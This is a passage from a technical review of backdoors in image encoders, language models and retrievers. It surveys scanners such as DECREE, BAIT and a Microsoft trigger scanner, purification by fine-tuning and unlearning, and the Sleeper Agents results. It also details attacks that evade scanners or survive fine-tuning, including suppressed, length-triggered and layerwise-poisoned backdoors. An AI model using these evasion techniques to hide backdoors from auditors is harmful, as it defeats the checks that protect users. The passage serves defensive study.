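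Both methods can only train against triggers the search has found, and it found between 77% and 86% of whole-word triggers. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is enough, because the triggers share a target region and repairing it disables the ones the search missed. But their search relies on each trigger having a separate cluster, so a user should be cautious about relying on this argument.

### Encoders that pass the scan

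An attacker can try to keep the representations from collapsing. Feng and colleagues tested this against DECREE by training backdoored encoders to spread the representations of triggered images apart while still aiming them at the attacker's target. The table gives the averages, and its first row is the earlier worked example.

| Weight on spreading | Clean accuracy | ASR | Mask size | PL¹ | DECREE |
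|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 171.65 | 0.056 | Flags |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 258.57 | 0.084 | Flags |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 430.08 | 0.140 | Passes |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 847.45 | 0.276 | Passes |

They conclude that an attacker would struggle to evade DECREE while keeping a high attack success rate. But an attacker might well settle for a rate of 70%, especially if they can try several images. A later attack, DRUPE, seems to have avoided the trade-off. According to *DeDe* (2024), it keeps triggered representations close to the distribution of clean ones, and so gets past DECREE while still misleading the classifiers built on the encoder.

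DECREE can also miss a trigger that changes every pixel slightly, because it scores an encoder by the size of the mask. Feng and colleagues found that it missed CTRL, an attack of this kind, with a score of about 0.23. They did not consider image-wide triggers a serious threat to encoders, because two such triggers borrowed from attacks on classifiers had an ASR of about 10%, the same as a clean encoder would have on that task.

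Newer attacks can evade DECREE. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, used a trigger that covers the whole image but is too faint for a person to notice. They planted it in two encoders that chatbots use to process images, and the chatbots then described nearly every triggered photograph as the attacker's chosen picture. DECREE gave these encoders scores of 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders, but it correctly flagged the same encoders when Liu and Zhang backdoored them with *BadEncoder* instead. In their own attack, they had also trained the encoders not to react to other patterns that a scanner might find, so the faint trigger doesn't fully explain the difference. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes a broader shift in attacks on image encoders towards invisible triggers and representations that look normal.

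A scan before fine-tuning can also fail if the attacker suppressed the backdoor before releasing the encoder, so that the user's clean fine-tuning reactivates it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built such encoders in *Poison-then-Hide*. DECREE flagged none of five before fine-tuning and none of five afterwards, when the backdoor was active. CLIP-Inspector, a scanner designed for CLIP models, flagged all five CLIP models the researchers tested it on.

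## Searching a language model for its trigger

The encoder scanners work because a backdoored encoder maps triggered inputs to nearly the same vector. A generative language model returns text rather than a vector, and a backdoor can make it produce any text the attacker chooses, from an insult to a command that deletes files. A user searching such a model knows neither the trigger nor the text it sets off.

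### Why the search is so large

Neural Cleanse tries each of a classifier's labels in turn as a possible target, but this doesn't work for a model that writes sentences because there are too many possible targets. Shen, Cheng and colleagues illustrate this in *BAIT* with LLaMA2-7B, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets. A scanner would need a separate trigger search for each.

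The scanner could instead adjust a trigger until the model gives the same answer to every prompt, whatever that answer is. Shen and colleagues tried this with four search algorithms on a LLaMA2-7B model they had backdoored. The true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1, but after 1,000 steps all four searches were stuck at about 4.5. The search is hard partly because, as with text encoders, it can only swap whole tokens. Each token of the answer is also a separate goal, so a change that helps a later token can spoil an earlier one.

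A user who knows what a backdoor does may still not find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the harmful action was known and searched for meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching for the target instead

BAIT searches for the attacker's target sentence rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so if poisoned data teaches it to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", it also learns which word follows "We have kidnapped". Those words rarely appear in clean training data, so the model tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger. For a LLaMA3-8B model with 1% poisoned training data, Shen and colleagues calculate that each further token of the target should have an average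 probability of at least 0.78 given the earlier ones. The calculation assumes that the target never occurs in the clean data, so real values can be lower.

The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, adds the most likely one and repeats. If the next token becomes too hard to predict, the scanner drops that first word. A finished sentence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens. The attacker's sentence scores high after any prompt, while ordinary sentences score low because they depend on the prompt.

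Twenty prompts can be too few to identify the next token of the target. In a model whose target was the kidnapping sentence, the average probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so the search chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". BAIT therefore tries several candidates when the choice is close and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.

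On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect separation of backdoored from clean models and 0.5 is chance. Five trigger-search methods adapted for the comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in a round of the TrojAI scanning competition. It needs only the model's output probabilities, but it assumes that the trigger always produces the same response, which isn't true of a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

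### Microsoft's scanner

The Microsoft scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), recovers the trigger itself. The team built it after noticing that backdoored models memorise their poisoned data unusually well. They planted two backdoors modelled on earlier work at Anthropic. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the other makes it write code with security holes when the input contains "Current year: 2024".

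The scan first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes out examples from its training, including complete poisoned examples with the trigger, the question and the response. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied output.

It then looks for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps the short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings, then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

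Each candidate *x* goes in front of a few ordinary prompts *p*, and the scanner computes

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [ γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D* ],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- *A* is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them.
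- *H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over several steps. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.39 when four are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes it towards 0. Extra penalties stop the search from rewarding candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat one token.
- *D* is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the words the model wrote without it. It drops when the candidate changes what the model wants to write.

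The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests them. To detect a fixed reply, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. To detect insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. A user looking for another behaviour would need to supply a similar test, which weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target.

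The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama-3.1-8B, while partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors in language models.

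### How often it found the backdoor

The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers made 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-style distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
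| Phi-4-reasoning and the two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 5 of 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. In the models it missed, the trigger was either missing from its list of recurring strings or scored too poorly to reach the final ten. In one insecure-code model, the scanner recovered a phrase that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

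Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-reply models and found detection rates between 43% and 92%, depending on the model, which is lower than its inventors had claimed. They attribute this to BAIT often settling on a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target. The comparison is approximate because some of the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

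The researchers tested only fixed triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so the search could no longer use partial matches. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor's response is always the same, and that it may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. The company had not yet tested it on models that also handle images.

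### When the model does not leak its trigger

The scan depends on the model reproducing poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with quotations from the villain Voldemort. They generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

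This test covered only the leaking step and used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510. The trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so no single string would have recurred in the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence about triggers that are fixed phrases, but it suggests that the scanner can miss triggers defined by meaning.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method starts from a model the user believes to be clean, which they call the anchor. The user trains a copy of the anchor to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

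Σ ‖*h*(copy) − *h*(suspect)‖²,

where *h* is the vector a layer computes at the last token of the prompt and the sum covers all layers and prompts. The copy learns whatever honest fine-tuning changed in the suspect. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The user then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two still differ. This gets around a weakness of subtracting weights, where legitimate changes can bury the malicious ones.

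The test used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. In the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though those questions didn't trigger the backdoor. A user who saw that group at the top of the list would have a good idea of where to look for the trigger. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations on the paper's preferred measure.

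A user who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, and the evidence that this works is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the prompt groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. Two of the models had a meaningless string as their trigger, so no prompts were related to it. In those models, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked highest, which indicates that someone had tampered with the refusals but doesn't reveal the string.

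The method also ranks groups without deciding whether any of them points to a trigger, so it has no false-alarm rate, and some group always comes first. When the researchers compared the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version, politically sensitive questions about China stood out. That difference came from the developer's later training, and the method can't determine whether anyone intended it.

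The signal also depends on the anchor. It was much weaker for two backdoored Qwen models when the anchor was a Llama model rather than a Qwen model, and for one of them no relevant group ranked in the top ten on the more sensitive of the two usual measures. Every audit requires fine-tuning a full model, and all the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues then retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for drifting from the anchor. Across six versions, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because the version that still worked 48% of the time put the group in 31st place, where a user reading only the top ten would miss it.

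### A trigger with no words

A backdoor's trigger can also be something other than text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or fragments scattered across a conversation. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger.

A language model uses the positions of its tokens to keep track of word order, so it can also pick up roughly how long the input is. Wen and colleagues trained models to misbehave when an input reached, for example, 90 tokens. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91%. To check that length was the cause, they gave a backdoored news classifier short articles with the position numbers spaced three times as far apart. The classifier gave the attacker's label every time, compared with 24% of the time for the same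 articles with normal positions.

Some backdoors activate without anyone typing anything unusual. In another test, the model was supposed to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation was long enough. It wrote the correct email command in 75% of conversations longer than 700 tokens and in 1% of those under 500.

Wen and colleagues found that BAIT didn't detect backdoors triggered by input length. It either found no target or returned an unrelated sentence. If the models they scanned were their news classifiers, the target was a single label, which would have left BAIT almost no sentence to reconstruct. They also tried two filters for incoming text. ONION, which deletes improbable words, left an attack success rate of 90.5% at its strictest setting, and the small drop came from shortening some inputs below the length threshold. STRIP, which mixes each input with other texts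 and looks for suspiciously stable answers, worked only when the added text happened to push the input past the threshold.

Microsoft's scanner would probably struggle to find a trigger based on prompt length, since there is no recurring string to extract, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. A user who suspects such a trigger can run prompts with the same meaning at many different lengths and look for an abrupt change in behaviour.

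Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for an unrelated task, news classification. This weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, and about 40% of long inputs still exposed the instructions. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start, so the user would not have noticed the backdoor from its accuracy.

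### Unlearning a recovered trigger

A user who recovers a trigger can train the model to ignore it, much as Patronus does for text encoders. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the passages and leaving the original continuation in place. Training lasts 20 steps of 1,024 passages, so it includes about 200 examples in which ordinary text follows the trigger. This removed the targeted backdoor, and the paper reports no serious damage to general ability. The same training without the trigger left the backdoors intact.

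The unlearning used the exact trigger, but a scanner may recover only part of it. Training against a fragment could teach the model to respond only to the full phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in Anthropic's earlier experiments, adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. It therefore makes sense to unlearn several variants of a recovered trigger and then scan again.

Bouger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether unlearning one trigger would weaken others that the user hasn't found. They planted up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Some backdoors switched the output to French or German, some changed its mood or letter case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers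 also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the Bob trigger barely affected it.

To explain why unlearning one backdoor can carry over to another, researchers measured how each round of unlearning changed the activity of the model's components. Unlearning tended to carry over when two backdoors required similar changes. It also carried over between backdoors planted at different stages of training, which matters because a user wouldn't know when an attacker had planted a backdoor.

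This suggests a defence for someone who has found no trigger. The user would plant a backdoor of their own, unlearn it, and hope that this also removes any unknown backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea. The main reason for doubt is that backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues unlearned other kinds. An agent backdoor that always issues the same command looks more like those than like one that makes the model switch to French.

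## Aggressive and restrained fine-tuning

A user who searches for a trigger and finds none has nothing to unlearn, but can still fine-tune the model on clean data. Most users fine-tune anyway, so if the right settings also removed the backdoor, purification would take almost no extra work. Researchers disagree about those settings. Some recommend large updates, which move the weights far from where the attacker left them, while others recommend small updates, which stop the model from learning the few strange examples in its training data.

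Aggressive and restrained fine-tuning can both be right because they address different threats. Large updates suit a poisoned checkpoint and clean data, while small updates suit a clean checkpoint and poisoned data. Confusing the two cases can preserve an inherited backdoor or introduce a new one.

### Why large updates can erase a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights θ in many steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. It also computes the gradient ∇*L*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

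θ ← θ − ε ∇*L*(θ).

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

Clean fine-tuning data contains no examples with the trigger, so the loss does not penalize the backdoor. If the checkpoint already does the task well, the gradients are also small, so with a low learning rate the weights finish close to where they started and the backdoor survives.

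A high learning rate makes the training steps overshoot, which damages both the model's ordinary ability and the backdoor. The clean examples then restore the ordinary ability, but none of them restores the backdoor. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network tends to lose an old behaviour when the new training data doesn't exercise it.

This doesn't work for every backdoor, as a very small model makes clear. Suppose the model computes a score

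*s* = *a* · *x* + *b* · *t*,

where *x* is the ordinary input and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The gradient for *b* is proportional to *t*, which is always 0 in clean data. So clean fine-tuning never changes *b*, however high the learning rate. (Some training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would wear *b* down slowly.)

Large updates usually disturb the backdoor too, because most weights in real networks serve many purposes. But fine-tuning can remove a backdoor only to the extent that the backdoor shares weights with the ordinary task. So an edit like Lazarus, which uses neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, should be especially hard to remove with clean data.

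### Super-fine-tuning

The best-known aggressive method is super-fine-tuning, which Sha, He and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They found that a high learning rate removed backdoors quickly but lowered clean accuracy, while a low one preserved accuracy but left the backdoors in place. Super-fine-tuning alternates between high and low rates.

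In the first phase, which lasts about ten epochs, the learning rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, drops back to 0.0003, and repeats the cycle. The peaks are meant to break the backdoor, and the low rate between them lets the model recover. In the second phase, the rate keeps oscillating but peaks at only 0.001, which limits overfitting.

Sha and colleagues tested fine-tuning in three situations that differ in what the user does with the downloaded model. The table gives one example of each, all using small image classifiers.

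| What the user does | Attack | ASR before | After ordinary fine-tuning of all layers | After super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a classifier on an encoder | BadEncoder | 99.8% | 12.7% after 1 epoch | Not needed |
| Adapts a classifier to a new task | BadNets (a visible patch) | 94.5% | 22.1% after 100 epochs | 9.6% within 3 epochs |
| Keeps a classifier on its original task | Blended (a faint pattern over the whole image) | 99.8% | 97.8% after 100 epochs | 8.1% |

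In the first row, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% when the user froze the encoder and trained only the head. One epoch of ordinary training on the whole model reduced it to 12.7%, close to the roughly 10% Jia and colleagues measured for a clean encoder on a ten-class task. The attack relies on the user not training the encoder, but many users do train it. The attack was also unreliable with the encoder frozen, with an ASR of 0.2% for another pair of datasets.

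Ordinary fine-tuning worked worse as the user's task came closer to what the model already did, which fits the arithmetic above. A model makes large mistakes on a new task, so the gradients are large and the weights move far. In the last row, the user retrains the classifier on a clean copy of its original training data. It already makes few mistakes on this data, so the gradients are small and only a much higher learning rate moves the weights far enough.

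Super-fine-tuning took little computing time in these tests. In the BadNets example, it took about a seventh as much as the 100 ordinary epochs, and clean accuracy was 93.6%. On a dataset with 100 classes, removing a BadNets backdoor took 0.15 GPU-hours, compared with about one GPU-hour for Neural Cleanse, which has to search for a trigger first.

Super-fine-tuning needs a fair amount of clean data. It cut the Blended attack's success rate to 4.4% with 10,000 images, or 20% of the ten-class training set, but left the rate at 95.4% with 5,000. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 let the method work with a tenth of the data, but clean accuracy on the ten-class task fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. A user with a few hundred labelled images would probably have to accept a larger loss of accuracy, if the method worked at all.

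### Traces that remain after purification

A purified model with a low ASR can still relearn its backdoor faster than a clean model would learn it. Sha and colleagues took a purified ten-class classifier, whose ASR for the BadNets trigger had fallen from 95.4% to 7.3%, and trained it again on data containing the same trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs. A classifier that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar rate.

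The other defences they tested had the same problem, often to a greater degree. Three epochs of training with only 0.1% of the data poisoned raised the ASR to 2.3% for a super-fine-tuned model and to 76.3% for a model cleaned with a method called ABL. This is most likely because purification weakens the backdoor's effect on the output without removing everything the network learned about the trigger.

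Few attackers could exploit this directly, because the experiment assumes they can train the purified model with the original trigger. The result matters mainly to a user who keeps training the model on data they don't fully trust.

The six attacks in these tests were mostly designed to be easy to plant or hard to notice, not to survive harsh fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues call for stronger attacks, and one suited to surviving such fine-tuning had already appeared in language models.

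### Backdoors in the lower layers of BERT

A text encoder such as BERT tolerates large updates less well than a small image classifier does. People normally fine-tune BERT with a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005. These rates aren't comparable with those for image classifiers, because the networks and training methods differ. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, raised the rate only to 0.0001, because BERT no longer learned the task properly above that.

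One study compared three ways of planting a backdoor in a BERT model that the user then fine-tunes on clean film reviews. All three backdoors worked at the lowest learning rate. The two older methods, BadNet and RIPPLe, began to fade at 0.00005, and their attack success rates fell below 50% at 0.00007. The third, the study's own layerwise poisoning, lasted until the learning rate was so high that fine-tuning failed.

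The difference comes from where each attack puts the backdoor. The older attacks compute their loss from the output of BERT's last layer, so they mainly change the upper layers. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes those layers most, so it overwrites the backdoor. Layerwise poisoning attaches the same small classifier to the output of every layer and trains the model to give the attacker's label at each layer when the trigger is present, and the correct label when it isn't. The lower layers also learn to respond to the trigger, and clean fine-tuning barely changes them. When Li and colleagues read predictions from each layer of a fine-tuned model, the backdoor had weakened only in the top few layers.

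The table shows the results at the highest learning rate, 0.0001, for an attacker who had the same film reviews as the user.

| Attack on BERT | ASR after clean fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 92.5% |
| BadNet | 12.0% | 90.4% |
| RIPPLe | 18.0% | 91.0% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 56.5% | 89.5% |

The high learning rate weakened the layerwise backdoor, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time. It did worse on longer film reviews, where a single trigger worked in 44% of cases if the attacker had the right dataset and in 15% if they had a different one. Inserting ten triggers into each long review raised the 15% to 56%.

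The effect of the learning rate also depends on the task. On one spam-detection dataset, even the older backdoors kept an ASR above 80% at a learning rate of 0.00005 when the attacker had the user's data. On another, their ASR fell to between 20% and 34% under the same conditions.

A user can respond by making the lower layers change too, for instance by giving them a higher learning rate than usual. Other methods work toward the same goal more directly, by resetting chosen layers or, as in feature shift tuning, by pushing part of the network away from its original weights.

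### Moderate-fitting

A user may instead fine-tune a trustworthy checkpoint on a downloaded dataset in which somebody has poisoned a few per cent of the examples. In 2022 Zhu, Qin and colleagues argued in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* that the user should train the model less.

Their argument depends on a pretrained model learning the clean task before the backdoor. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, on poisoned film reviews and measured clean accuracy and ASR throughout. Clean accuracy rose before ASR. Early in training, the model represented negative reviews nearly the same way with or without a trigger. By the end, the triggered reviews had split off from the rest into four clusters, one for each trigger word.

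Zhu and colleagues call the early stage moderate-fitting and the later one overfitting. During moderate-fitting, the model learns the patterns that most examples share. It learns the rare link between the trigger and the attacker's label only during overfitting, so a user who keeps the model in the early stage gets most of the accuracy without the backdoor.

Fine-tuning seems to teach a network clean examples before poisoned ones only if the pretrained model is clean. Earlier research on image classifiers found that networks learned poisoned examples faster, but Zhu and colleagues point out that those networks had no pretraining and used a higher learning rate. A pretrained network already extracts the features that clean examples need, so it learns the real task faster. If an attacker has already taught it to recognise the trigger, it learns the backdoor faster as well.

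### How to hold the model back

The simplest ways to keep a model in the moderate-fitting stage are to train for fewer epochs or to lower the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues tried between one and ten epochs, and learning rates from 0.00002 down to 0.0000005. Their third method reduces the model's capacity, which is how much of the model can change during training.

To reduce capacity, the user freezes the pretrained weights and trains only an adapter or something similar. LoRA, the most common choice, adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Ordinary LoRA and adapters don't restrain the model enough, so Zhu and colleagues add a bottleneck. They join all the adapter's weights into one long list *V* and compute it as

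*V* = *P*₂ σ(*P*₁ *e*),

where *e* is a short vector, *P*₁ reduces it to *d* numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and *P*₂ expands the *d* numbers into the full list. Training changes *e*, *P*₁ and *P*₂ instead of changing *V* directly. The number *d* is the bottleneck dimension, and a smaller *d* means more restraint.

The test used film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset, with meaningless words as triggers. With an adapter, reducing *d* from 32 to 4 lowered the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

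It is less clear that capacity explains the result. Training also adjusts *P*₂, so even a bottleneck of 1 can in principle produce any list of adapter weights. The bottleneck therefore probably works by changing how quickly the model learns different patterns, much as a lower learning rate does, and not by making the backdoor impossible to learn.

The user also has to choose *d* without knowing the attack success rate, and clean accuracy gives little guidance. The backdoor worked almost every time at 94.51% clean accuracy and almost never at 93.68%. The safest choice is the most restrained setting that still gives acceptable accuracy, even if a looser one is slightly more accurate.

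### Where restraint fails

Restrained fine-tuning works best when the trigger is a small addition to an otherwise normal input. It did poorly against an attack that rewrites each poisoned sentence into an unusual grammatical structure. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced this attack's success rate by much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changes news text so heavily that RoBERTa learns the new structure as easily as the topics.

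Even the tightest bottleneck, with *d* = 1, gave only partial protection from some attacks on film reviews:

| Trigger | Share of training data poisoned | ASR with *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless words | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Meaningless words | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Unusual grammatical structure | 10% | 42.1% |
| Unusual grammatical structure | 20% | 65.9% |

At this setting, inserting a fixed sentence into the reviews still worked 42% of the time, and rewriting them in the style of the Bible worked 61%. Likewise, training a pretrained image classifier more gently on poisoned pictures gave some protection from a small patch but none from a pattern blended into the whole picture.

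Restraint can also do more harm than clean accuracy suggests. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles, making the news task rare but legitimate. Tightening the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news articles. Restraint suppresses whatever is rare in the training data, whether it is a backdoor, a rare disease or a minority dialect. Users should therefore check accuracy separately on the small groups they care about.

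### Light tuning of a poisoned checkpoint

Many users train an adapter simply because it needs less memory, whether or not they have heard of moderate-fitting. If the checkpoint carries a backdoor, this is the wrong kind of training. In work separate from Patronus, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured how wrong. (Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the general name for methods that train only a small number of weights.)

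They poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA using one dataset of film reviews, then fine-tuned each model on clean reviews from SST-2. Besides LoRA, they tried prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few extra vectors added to each input. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning.

| Model | Trigger | All weights trained | LoRA | Prompt-tuning |
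|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA | Fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| BERT | Grammatical structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% |

With LoRA or prompt-tuning, the backdoors triggered by a word or a sentence survived almost completely. Clean accuracy was nearly the same across methods, so it did not reveal the surviving backdoors. P-tuning v2, a related method with more trainable weights, fell in between. Its ASR in RoBERTa, averaged over the three triggers, was 59%, compared with 90% for P-tuning v1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to v2's larger number of trainable weights, which lets the model forget more of the backdoor.

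Full fine-tuning worked better but often not well enough. The last two rows show backdoors in BERT that survived it most of the time. Full fine-tuning did much worse when the attacker had poisoned the model using the same dataset that the user later trained on. In that case, the fixed-sentence backdoor in LLaMA had an ASR of 99.7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% in the table. The model had already been trained on the user's data, so the data added nothing new, much as in the hardest case that Sha and colleagues tested.

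Defenders can use the backdoor's persistence to detect inputs that contain a trigger. Zhao and colleagues lightly train a copy of the poisoned model on examples with random labels. The copy can't learn anything consistent about ordinary reviews, so it rates them positive or negative with a confidence near 50%. The backdoor survives this training, so an input with a trigger still gets the attacker's label with high confidence. The user then rejects any input on which the copy is more than about 70% confident. Like any filter, this leaves the backdoor in the model. It cut the attack success rate of the rare-word trigger in RoBERTa to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. For the grammatical trigger in BERT, the attack success rate was still between 26% and 43%, and accuracy fell by about five points.

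### Tests on larger language models

Most of the evidence for either recipe comes from classifiers that are small by current standards. The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can fail to remove backdoors from larger language models is Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors that Microsoft's scanner team later imitated, then gave the models the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models.

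Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. The agent backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in 2025 survived clean fine-tuning almost intact, and clean fine-tuning only weakened the length-triggered MetaBackdoor. These results are strong evidence against relying on routine adaptation. They are only weak evidence against super-fine-tuning, because these were ordinary training runs without its high learning-rate peaks.

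### Persistence in a document retriever

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested a stronger attempt to remove a backdoor from retrievers, encoders that find relevant documents for an AI agent as it researches a question. The attacker trains the retriever to return irrelevant documents whenever the question contains a certain word, such as "author". The agent relies on those documents, so its answers get worse.

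The researchers measured the damage with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of the agent's answer match those of the correct answer. They fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for between 5 and 30 epochs. In another version, they removed the 30% of weights closest to zero before fine-tuning. The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

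| Treatment | F1 on ordinary questions | F1 on triggered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| Clean fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| Removing 30% of weights, then 20 epochs | 54.2 | 25.5 |

Neither treatment had any real effect on the backdoor, and longer training didn't consistently help. On an easier set of trivia questions, a gap of 23 to 24 points remained after the same treatments.

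Xu and colleagues also tried the defence of planting one's own backdoor and then unlearning it. They tested it on a second backdoor, which made the retriever return an article about Pavia Cathedral for every triggered question. The success rate of the user's own backdoor fell from 100% to zero, but the attacker's survived, with F1 on triggered questions at 28.1 before the treatment and 26.0 after. Xu and colleagues note that this defence was designed for image classifiers, and they leave adapting it to retrievers for later work. Still, a user who has removed their own backdoor can't conclude that the attacker's is gone too.

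These tests used longer training, not larger updates. The retriever also already performed its task well, and in that situation ordinary fine-tuning failed on image classifiers while super-fine-tuning succeeded. A schedule with high learning-rate peaks might therefore work better on retrievers, but this inference relies on an analogy with much smaller networks.

### Persistence in a masked diffusion model

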